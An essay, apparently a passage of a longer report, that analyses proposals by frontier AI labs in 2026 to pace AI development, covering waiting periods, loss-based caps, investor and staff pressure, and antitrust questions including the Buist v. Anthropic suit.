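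The other step was a waiting period. Amodei wants the law to bar a much more capable new model from helping to improve future frontier models for its first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying this for 14 days, according to 凤凰网's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). The delay is meant to prevent the fastest form of the loop, in which a model starts improving its successor as soon as its own training ends.

A wait like this sets a minimum length for each turn of the loop. If every generation of models has to wait 14 days before it can work on the next, there can be at most 26 generations in a year, however fast the AI works. A 60-day wait would allow about six, and a 90-day wait about four. When a generation takes several months, a two-week wait changes little, because people and older models carry on working in the meantime. The 14-day trial is therefore an easy promise to keep now, but it could become a much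 harder one if the loop speeds up to a few days per turn, which is the situation Amodei fears.

OpenAI's essay, signed by Altman, its president Greg Brockman and the company, proposed capping how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the cap as safety techniques improve. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused the training and evaluation of its strongest models in September, at what it called "a real competitive cost". Rivals who did not know about the pause at the time had no reason to respond with restraint of their own.

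### How should the labs measure their speed?

A cap requires a way to measure what it limits. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that labs compare themselves by perplexity, and he published OpenAI's figures to start the process.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. It is calculated from the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. With natural logarithms, perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. On a set of internal code that OpenAI kept out of training, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1, the number of equally likely tokens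 that would leave the same uncertainty about what comes next.

Pachocki proposed that the labs adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and cross each one only after their ability to monitor and understand AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone.

The data also showed that there might be little time to agree on a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's 13 published models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the old rate, a lab would have taken about eleven months to reach a limit 0.02 below its current loss. At the new rate, it would take less than seven weeks.

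Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but doubted that loss could be the basis of a limit. Each lab measures loss on its own private code, so 0.80 at one lab may not mean the same as 0.80 at another. Loss also does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which trainers reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet score 127 and 142.5 on the general capability index that Kaplan uses, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If the labs capped only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous path. The navies responded similarly to a limit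 on battleships in the 1920s, spending the money on cruisers instead.

Kaplan prefers to compare several measures at once and to have evaluators inside the labs check them. A limit on computing power also looks weak, because a lab that keeps finding more efficient methods can advance quickly while staying under it. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less.

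By 8 December the two companies still disagreed about the unit of measurement and the point at which to slow down, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026). Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) describes them as agreeing on measuring but not on the limit. The disagreement is partly technical, but it may also be strategic. A cap on loss would constrain a lab less if it got more of its progress from reinforcement learning, so each lab has a reason to favour the scale that constrains its rival more. Nothing in the exchange shows that either lab chose its position for that reason.

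The exchange is still the clearest case of one lab's openness drawing a similar response from another. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. Anthropic followed twelve days later, which Kaplan described as "responding in kind". In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary written before Anthropic's reply, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an outside researcher who thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had.

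A drawback of this kind of openness is that, in the race models of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that learn they are close in capability tend to take more risks. Anthropic's chart shows three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and the last is a marked improvement on the best model the company sells. OpenAI cannot work out the exact gap between the labs from the chart, because they measure loss on different code, but it can see that Anthropic is moving fast.

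### What kind of promise was each one?

Press coverage often conflated the different kinds of statements made in 2026. The table separates unconditional promises, which the speaker can keep alone, from conditional promises and from requests for government to impose restraint.

| Date | Who | What they put forward | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic | An option to slow or pause, with verification | Conditional on other labs |
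| 14 July | Hassabis | A standards body under federal oversight | Request to government |
| 28 July | Lab employees, including Amodei | Tools for pacing AI development | Request to government |
| 12 September | Amodei | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Unconditional |
| 12 September | Amodei | Common limits on the rate of progress | Conditional on other labs, with government help |
| 12 September | Musk, Altman, Hassabis | Agreement with Amodei's direction | No stated action |
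| 22 November | Pachocki | Common limits based on loss | Conditional on other labs |
| 30 November | Amodei | A delay of at least six weeks and a 14-day waiting period | Unconditional |
| 30 November | Amodei | Five principles for legislation | Request to government |
| 30 November | Altman and Brockman | A moving cap for the whole industry | Conditional on other labs |

The unconditional promises in the table all come from one company, and they are small compared with the one or two years Amodei hoped to gain. Six weeks is about a ninth of one year. Proposals that involve larger sacrifices are more likely to depend on other labs or on Congress.

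The table also contains no promise by one lab head to another. The leaders addressed the public, legislators or "the industry". If Vanberg's finding applies here, such statements may bind them less than a promise made directly to a rival.

Most private conversations between lab heads are not public. Altman has mentioned discussing the need to slow down, and talks on a joint safety body reportedly took place, but the public cannot tell whether anyone in these discussions committed to a specific limit. If someone did, the restraint should eventually be visible in the labs' behavior.

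### Did anyone slow down?

The labs kept releasing models, which is the easiest part of their work to observe. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was already on the market, and Google launched its Neon model near the end of the month. But Amodei had said that pacing would not mean halting training or technical progress. Release dates are also poor evidence of whether a lab is showing restraint, because it can sell a finished model while holding back the next one, or delay a release while continuing to develop faster models in private.

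METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted this finding with Amodei's call for a slowdown.

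The contrast is less damning than it looks, because the estimate covers progress that was largely under way before the September essay, and Amodei had not promised that Anthropic would slow down alone. But it does show how much restraint would be needed to offset the doubling in speed. Even if all of Anthropic's progress stopped for the six weeks of its delay, the other 46 weeks of the year would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate. To return to its earlier speed, the company would have to halve its pace for the whole year.

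METR's report also shows the limits of outside observation. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable in a race, but the redactions prevent rivals from checking the report's conclusion.

The training pauses are the best evidence that someone held back. OpenAI's September pause was over before most people heard of it, and Anthropic's will not be complete until at least January. Outsiders have only the companies' own accounts of both. A delay can also have several causes, such as a shortage of chips or a technique that is not ready, and a company would prefer to call any of them caution. Still, both companies disclosed delays they could have kept quiet, and Anthropic named a month, which gives people a way to check its account.

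Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed the same essay, but all the training pauses and published loss curves that autumn came from the other two companies. In terms of a four-player game, two players contributed a little and two expressed support.

### The sceptics and the supporters

David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, wrote on 12 September that OpenAI and Anthropic should start pacing themselves before any law required it. Otherwise, he wrote, their appeal would be "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. The argument has force, because a rule that requires the same number of lawyers and auditors at every company is much easier for a large lab to bear than for a start-up. The timing also supports it, since the endorsements came 51 days before congressional elections, while legislators were asking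 for a crackdown. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first may have been the labs' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

Dave Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University, had made a broader complaint two years earlier in The Atlantic, in *It's Time to Stop Taking Sam Altman at His Word* (2024). Karpf argued that Altman's grand claims about the future distracted investors and the public from the shortcomings of the products on sale. AI has since improved enough to disprove much of his low estimate of the technology, but his advice to judge executives by their conduct still holds. It applies equally to warnings, because a company that says its next model may be too dangerous to build is also telling investors how powerful that model will be.

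Many of the users who replied to the November essays were harsher. One hoped that Google would crush both companies, and another accused Anthropic of seeking a federal charter like a bank's and OpenAI of begging for a freeze before its money ran out. A news site picked out these anonymous comments, so they are weak evidence of public opinion, but they show that restraint carries a commercial risk, since some customers take it as a reason to go elsewhere.

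Supporters can answer Sacks's dare by pointing to what the two companies did afterwards. OpenAI gave rivals information that it had kept private since at least 2019, which Mowshowitz, citing METR, says was a real sacrifice. Anthropic postponed its next model with no law requiring it. Companies that want only to capture a regulator do not usually make such sacrifices first. Small unilateral steps could also plausibly influence other labs through hiring. Amodei recounts asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them to join. After a few such messages, other companies become much more interested in those practices. This could spread evaluators or safety tests even among labs that do not trust each other. It seems less likely to spread slowness, because a lab that slows down loses the lead that attracts many of the same people.

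Pachocki's own view also counts against a purely cynical reading. In an interview published on 7 December and summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026), he said that the labs want to slow down, but that a company acting alone risks handing control of the technology to whichever lab does not. This is an honest description of a stag hunt, but a player planning to defect would say the same. Events in January could settle much of the disagreement between sceptics and supporters. If Anthropic starts training on time and its rivals have used the interval to overtake it, other labs will have learned that a lab loses ground by holding back. If Anthropic delays again, or another lab announces a matching delay, the September statements will have begun to influence what labs do.

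### What can the labs agree while China is outside?

Sacks and other investors also objected that any slowdown lets China catch up. Amodei partly accepts this, since democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's before Chinese projects pull ahead. That limits any slowdown the four lab heads might agree on, and the limit shrinks with the lead. If the lead were six months, the four could not gain the year or two that Amodei wanted, however much they trusted one another.

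In September Trump hosted China's president, Xi Jinping, and the two countries announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei's November essay applauded the channel. The channel resembles the Cold War hotlines, which helped governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. Reporting incidents doesn't require either country to slow down, so they can agree to it even if neither intends to.

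Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The public accounts differ on what the leaders agreed, and neither side has announced a limit on training.

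Amodei's essay called pausing infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. About a week later, in early December, he was willing to back a global pause if China joined, according to a Digital Journal headline. The two positions are compatible if China's participation removes his main objection. But the offer requires nothing of Anthropic until Beijing accepts, and no lab head can make that happen by talking to the other three.

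## What changes when the person talking answers to investors?

When Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk talk about slowing down, each speaks for a company whose shareholders, directors and staff can make restraint harder or easier for him. In most experiments on communication, by contrast, people spend their own money and answer to nobody afterwards. Fewer studies test groups, or people acting for groups, in the same kinds of dilemma.

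### Groups and their representatives

Groups generally compete harder than individuals do. In *Beyond the Group Mind*, Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003) combined 130 comparisons of groups and individuals in games that mix shared and opposing interests. They attribute the gap to greed (groups are keener to exploit the other side) and fear (groups are more afraid of being exploited). The gap was wider when the conflict of interest was severe, when members made one decision together rather than separate ones, and when participants could talk freely.

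Talking does not close the gap in cooperation between individuals and groups, though it may still help groups cooperate. Suppose that 40 per cent of individuals and 30 per cent of groups cooperate without talking, and that talking raises these figures to 80 and 50. The gap grows from 10 points to 30 even though both cooperate more. If something like this explains the result, the large gains from talking among individuals are too optimistic a guide to companies. The gap was smaller when the experimenters had the opponent reciprocate than when the opponent always cooperated. A lab that visibly matches its rivals' restraint may therefore have more influence on them than one that holds back whatever they do.

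A chief executive is one person acting for a group. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on this situation with 630 students at five German universities. In the basic game, six players had 40 euros each and could put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a shared climate account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached 120 euros, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90 per cent chance of losing it. A fair share was therefore 20 euros each.

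In another version, 18 students formed six "countries" of three. One member of each country played with the money of all three, and the target rose to 360 euros. Everybody saw every contribution after each round, but the representatives could not talk to one another. The experiment therefore measures the effect of representation alone, not how well representatives keep promises.

The computer picked the first representatives at random, so the only difference between them and the six individuals was that they acted for others who were watching. In the first game, nine of the 15 groups of individuals reached the target, but only five of the 15 groups of representatives did. The representatives also contributed significantly less. Milinski and colleagues cite Reinders Folmer and colleagues (2012), who found that people acting for a group have more competitive goals and expect others to be more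 competitive too. Knowing that their group will judge the result may add to the pressure.

Each country could then keep its representative or vote for another. The representatives who won re-election after the first game had contributed less than those who lost. Students whose own election pledges were selfish voted for selfish candidates 71 per cent of the time, but students with fair pledges voted for fair candidates 79 per cent of the time. Representatives largely kept their pledges, and selfish representatives who won re-election remained selfish in 34 of 42 cases.

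Ten of the 15 groups of representatives nevertheless reached the target in the third game, because the fair players paid extra to make up for the selfish ones, whom Milinski and colleagues call extortioners. In one group of six individuals, three players gave 44 euros between them instead of 60, and the other three made up the missing 16. The selfish players ended with about 25 euros each and the fair players with about 15, which was still better than losing nearly everything.

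This rescue might not work in an AI race. In the climate game, one player can give an extra euro to replace a euro that another withheld. But if one lab rushes a dangerous system, a second lab cannot cancel the danger by being twice as careful. Investors who reward the toughest negotiator could therefore do more damage than the voters in the experiment did.

People can also use a representative to get a result they would hesitate to bring about themselves. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, often close to nothing. Delegating can also shift blame. When the people who lose out can punish someone, the person who handed over the decision can often avoid punishment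 because it falls on the delegate.

A modern company has several such layers. A saver invests in a fund, the fund owns shares, and shareholders elect directors, who appoint a chief executive. Each of these people can see a decision to race as someone else's, even if they would all have felt uneasy making it alone.

### Playing at being a lab

Experimenters can't put students in charge of a frontier lab, but people can role-play running one. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a tabletop exercise called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the United States, China and two technology companies. They negotiate with each other, choose policies and divide up their research capacity, and they can keep some of these choices secret. A facilitator then decides the results,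 partly by rolling dice.

The companies almost always raced when all research was public. They told governments that safety was important but often neglected it in their own work. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. In those games, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity chose to defect. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns, but no team ever took it.

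Some teams agreed to pause before anyone had reached that stage, and these games often ended better, though the facilitators thought such caution was perhaps less realistic. The pattern resembles the last-round problem in the money games, because players find it hardest to hold back when they are one move from the prize.

Role-play is weak evidence, though, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge many of the reasons. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, recalled what had happened and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The game also had AI advance faster than its designers expected in reality and gave the teams conditions for winning, and the players did not risk their own jobs or money.

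The players were also unusual. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and five took place at conferences of effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI risk. Their refusal to wait is more striking because such people might be expected to take the chance. But players who think real labs are reckless will probably play their own lab that way, so the study is better evidence of how informed people expect companies to behave than of how companies behave.

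### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026 and published the full document on 26 October. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). By word count, that section is more than four times as long as the one Meta wrote before it went public, according to the figures in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

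Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from one AI catastrophe, and that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

Anthropic was more guarded about slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as ruling out any slowdown that does not apply across the industry. Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. An investor who bought shares on that basis would have reason to object to a long pause.

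The same investor could hardly object to every delay. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had put off training a new base model for more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft. It also disclosed that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue. Lawyers write such passages mainly to prevent lawsuits, but the passages also give managers some freedom, because shareholders who knew about a cost when they bought have a weaker complaint when the company incurs it. Five weeks after publishing the prospectus, Anthropic announced the further, unilateral delay to its next model.

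### What directors owe, and to whom

Company law does not oblige any of the labs to race. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests with its stated mission, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). OpenAI's commercial arm became one in October 2025. Under an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, its directors were to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security.

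This form of company allows directors to hold back but does little to force them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the mission, so the public cannot enforce the mission in court. Directors of ordinary companies, such as Google's parent Alphabet, also have wide discretion. Courts rarely overturn a business decision that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest, and a board could defend a slowdown as protecting the company from a disaster.

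Investors will also find it hard to replace Anthropic's leaders. Mowshowitz explains that the founders will largely control the company through a special class of share. With the employees' support, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would take charge once enough founders had left. The voters in the climate game could remove a representative who gave too much away, but ordinary buyers of Anthropic shares will not have that power.

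### Who pays for the computers?

Investors have a stronger hold on the labs through money. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly 800 billion dollars on computing and had 131 billion dollars on hand. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 16.8 billion dollars. At that rate, the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue, and the company has other expenses to pay.

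OpenAI's finances look tighter. Morningstar's *OpenAI missed multiple revenue targets* puts the company's fixed infrastructure obligations at $1.15 trillion and notes that its revenue can vary. ThePrint puts annualised revenue at roughly $40 billion, so the obligations equal nearly 29 years of sales at that rate. Fortune repeats a report that OpenAI lost $38.5 billion in 2025 and another $3.7 billion in the first three months of 2026.

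The payments are spread over several years and both companies have been growing fast, so these ratios don't mean that either will fail. But the companies can meet commitments of this size only if they keep growing. A lab that delays a model also delays the income from it, while most of its costs continue. That kind of strain made cartels more likely to collapse.

Google DeepMind depends less on outside funding because Alphabet earns large profits from advertising. Its leaders could accept a delay more easily, but they have to persuade a parent company with other priorities.

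### Does it help to stay private?

When the four lab heads endorsed pacing in September, Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He told Fortune that the industry could not let "egos or incentives for profit" get in the way (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Staying private would spare OpenAI from explaining a slowdown to public shareholders every quarter.

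Altman had made this argument before the September declarations. He wrote to staff that self-improving AI might change the world in surprising ways and that there might be "good reasons to be a private company" in the meantime, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. But there were also commercial reasons to wait. Citing the New York Times, The Decoder reports that advisers warned OpenAI about volatile markets, and that Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion, compared with $730 billion at the last private valuation. The decision not to sell shares is therefore weak evidence of willingness to give up money for safety.

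Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 13 per cent in a day on the news that the sale might slip to 2027. Even when a company is private, a delay can cost its investors' own shareholders money.

Anthropic chose to go ahead with its share sale. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but argues that it comes second to commercial ambition, since he is not worried enough to delay going public. Selling shares does not require a company to race, and the money could pay for a pause. Still, a listing gives many more people a direct interest in the next quarter's sales.

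### Would investors punish a slowdown?

The effect of investor pressure depends on whether investors object to slower growth itself or only to losing ground to a rival. For example, suppose a lab's leader in the two-lab game loses 3 points for breaking a promise. Without pressure from investors, the leader holds back if the rival is more likely than not to do the same.

Now suppose that investors take *r* points from the lab's leader only if the lab holds back while its rival races. To hold back, the leader must then put the probability that the rival will also hold back above (1 + *r*)/(2 + *r*). This threshold is 75 per cent when *r* = 2 and 90 per cent when *r* = 8. Such investors make promises more fragile, but they would still accept a credible agreement across the industry.

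Investors who dislike slower growth are harder to satisfy. If they take *f* points from the leader whenever the lab holds back, joint restraint is worth only 3 − *f*. Racing while the rival holds back is worth 5 − 3, or 2. If *f* is more than 1, the leader races even when certain that the rival will hold back.

There are signs that investors mind slower growth. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 per cent in three months, a rate that would more than quadruple it in a year, yet Mowshowitz reports that the company's estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4 per cent on the news. But Anthropic had also lost ground to OpenAI that summer, so the fall may have been partly a response to its rank.

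Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded when the lab heads endorsed pacing in September, so neither had a share price that would show how its investors reacted.

Shares in AI companies fell sharply later in the autumn, which could either encourage or discourage restraint. If money for chips becomes scarce, the labs will slow down with or without an agreement, so they would give up less by making one. But a company that needs to raise money from nervous investors has more reason to impress them with a stronger model, and less reason to care what happens in later years.

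Some investors should favour a joint slowdown because they own stakes in competing labs. In the two-lab table, the labs' combined payoff is 6 if both hold back, 5 if one races and 2 if both race, so an investor with equal stakes in both would want both to hold back. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and index funds will hold shares in every large lab that goes public. Nvidia's interest is mixed, however, because it also sells chips to all the labs in the race.

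Investors also share some of the danger. Anthropic told them that a serious accident with another company's AI could hurt Anthropic's business, which gives its shareholders a reason to want caution at OpenAI and Google. But shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If a disaster did ten times as much damage as a lab was worth, the lab's owners would bear only about a tenth of the loss through their shares. They are therefore likely to accept more risk than the public would, unless they think the disaster would harm them personally.

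### Staff and recruits

Employees have a more direct way to press for restraint, because the labs depend on a few people whom rivals would gladly hire. Karpf mentions eight- or nine-figure pay offers to top engineers. Ortutay notes that Anthropic's prospectus lists losing key staff as a risk.

Some of these people want the labs to slow down, as the hundreds of signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* showed. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly confirmed that many researchers there and at OpenAI thought AI might wipe out humanity. Hubinger put the risk of that happening within ten years above 10 per cent. Oreskovic reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff the same week that the company was considering a slowdown. Amodei's essay came out four days after the resignation. The timing suggests that staff had some influence,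 but the Hugging Face incident was also pushing both leaders towards a slowdown.

Recruits can also put pressure on companies by telling the ones they turn down why, as Amodei asks them to. But they can only reward what they can see. A candidate will know whether a lab lets in outside evaluators, but probably won't know whether it is holding back a training run.

Staff do not always press for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Many owned a stake in the company and were about to get a chance to sell part of it. A share sale gives Anthropic's employees a similar interest in growth, though it may also give some of them enough money to resign on principle.

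In the climate game, selfish and fair voters mostly chose representatives like themselves. Anthropic's employees have a formal say in who controls the company, so the kind of people it hires may affect how long its leaders can keep a promise to hold back.

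## May competing AI labs legally agree to slow down?

Competing companies that agree on exact limits for their products may be breaking the law, so a lab's chief executive would need legal advice before proposing a slowdown to a rival, even if the lab's investors and staff all accepted one. By contrast, players in most of the experiments where talking helped could say almost anything, and the Colombian villagers held back more when they discussed exact limits.

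### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law since 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also benefits customers, for example through a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

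A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without hearing any justification. These include price-fixing and agreements to limit output, since rivals that all sell less can all charge more. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a coordinated pause has the same form as an agreement to limit output, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. Suppose four labs agree that none will release a stronger model before June. Even if prices don't change, customers who would have had one in March lose three months of use, and no lab can win them over by releasing earlier.

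A pause might still fail under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court called this defence "a frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public. A lab that defends a pause because competition in AI is too dangerous would be making much the same argument.

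Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from a lab. The engineers' ban also covered every project, however simple, whereas a pause could be limited to models that had failed a safety test. But a lab's lawyers have to consider the cost of testing this argument in court. Successful plaintiffs collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government has decided not to.

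### A more credible pause is easier to prosecute

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so the legal risk depends on how the labs arrange their pause. Felstead analyzes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other labs, which stop work on similar models. All the labs resume work once the danger is under control.

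Labs that each decide for themselves whether to stop, perhaps under public pressure, face little legal risk. If the labs sign a contract to stop together, a court could treat it as a plain limit on output. Alaga and Schuett also describe a middle version, in which each lab has its own contract with an auditor who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead thinks this version is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products.

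Notification, verification and consequences for cheating would help the labs trust one another, but they would also help a plaintiff prove an agreement. The law may also reward a lab that wants to leave the agreement. Shell asked for leniency after the members of its wax cartel fell out, and a lab that regretted a pause could also ask for it.

Anthropic's delay of its next model looks legally safe on this analysis, because the company announced it without waiting for other developers. Its June statement looks more like an offer, because it tied a slowdown to verified restraint by those developers.

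### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, says the case, Buist v. Anthropic, rests on a single claim under Section 1. The plaintiffs ask for triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement.

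Price-fixing suits usually rely on evidence of secret dealings. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint over the alleged slowdown agreement cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs instead allege that the labs' leaders proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies as the acceptance.

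The plaintiffs also use the labs' discussion of antitrust law against them. Amodei had written that the government should at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request shows the labs knew the risk, and that going ahead shows intent. Altman's statement can be read more innocently, since he was talking about starting work to reassure the public, and much of that work could be legal without an exemption.

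The claimed injury is unusual because no price went up. The plaintiffs say that subscribers pay for a stream of improvements, so a slower stream at the same price is an overcharge. As an invented example, if a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth only $18, each subscriber would lose $24 a year. Tripled damages would be $72 each, or $720 million for ten million subscribers. The real figures would be very hard to establish, because that would require showing how good the models would have become without the agreement. Levine reports that the plaintiffs concede that the effect has not yet reached the products.

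The plaintiffs also have to show that there was an agreement. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required antitrust complaints to contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and showing that rivals acted alike is not enough. The September replies were so vague that they were nearly worthless as promises, but that vagueness is one of the labs' best defences. The alleged private contacts could matter more. The plaintiffs say that company representatives had met regularly since July, and the case would be much stronger if those meetings covered the timing of models.

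By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, and none had responded. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October. The first case conference is on 23 December, so a ruling on whether a slowdown is legal is unlikely before 2027. No court has yet approved the suit as a class action.

### Washington's answer

Some senators had already tried to create an exemption, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), published on 17 September, the day before the subscribers sued. The subscribers could still say in their complaint that Congress had enacted no exemption and no agency had ordered the labs to coordinate.

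The administration was hostile to these proposals. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at once. He argued that regulation would keep newcomers out while the exemption would let incumbents cooperate (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and noted that President Trump sets AI policy. Trump had also rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

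The companies nonetheless took their request to both Congress and federal regulators. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as a broad exemption, although Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one. In business slang, digging a moat means making it hard for others to compete.

Ferguson's objection is strongest against a package of licences and exemptions lasting years. It is weaker against a short pause on only the most powerful models, because smaller companies could catch up in the meantime. But labs also have to consider what the enforcers believe, and in the autumn of 2026 the enforcers gave them little reason to expect leniency.

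### Is safety a cover for a cartel?

Amodei's essay offered labs a way to slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a phrase that the plaintiffs quote. Any solution to a prisoner's dilemma has to offer something like this, and so does a cartel. A judge therefore can't tell from the phrase whether the labs fear a disaster or want to compete less.

A joint slowdown could also be profitable. Training runs are among a lab's largest costs, and a lab can keep selling its current model for longer if its rivals have stopped improving theirs. The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake, but a sincere motive would not prove that customers were unharmed.

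The terms of an agreement are better evidence of its purpose. An agreement meant for safety would cover only models that tests show to be above a set level of danger, end when the danger was under control, and let outsiders check it. It would leave prices, customers and ordinary product releases alone. It would be reasonable to suspect the labs of limiting competition if they agreed to space out all their launches or kept the limits after the safety work was done.

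### Ways to make room for talks

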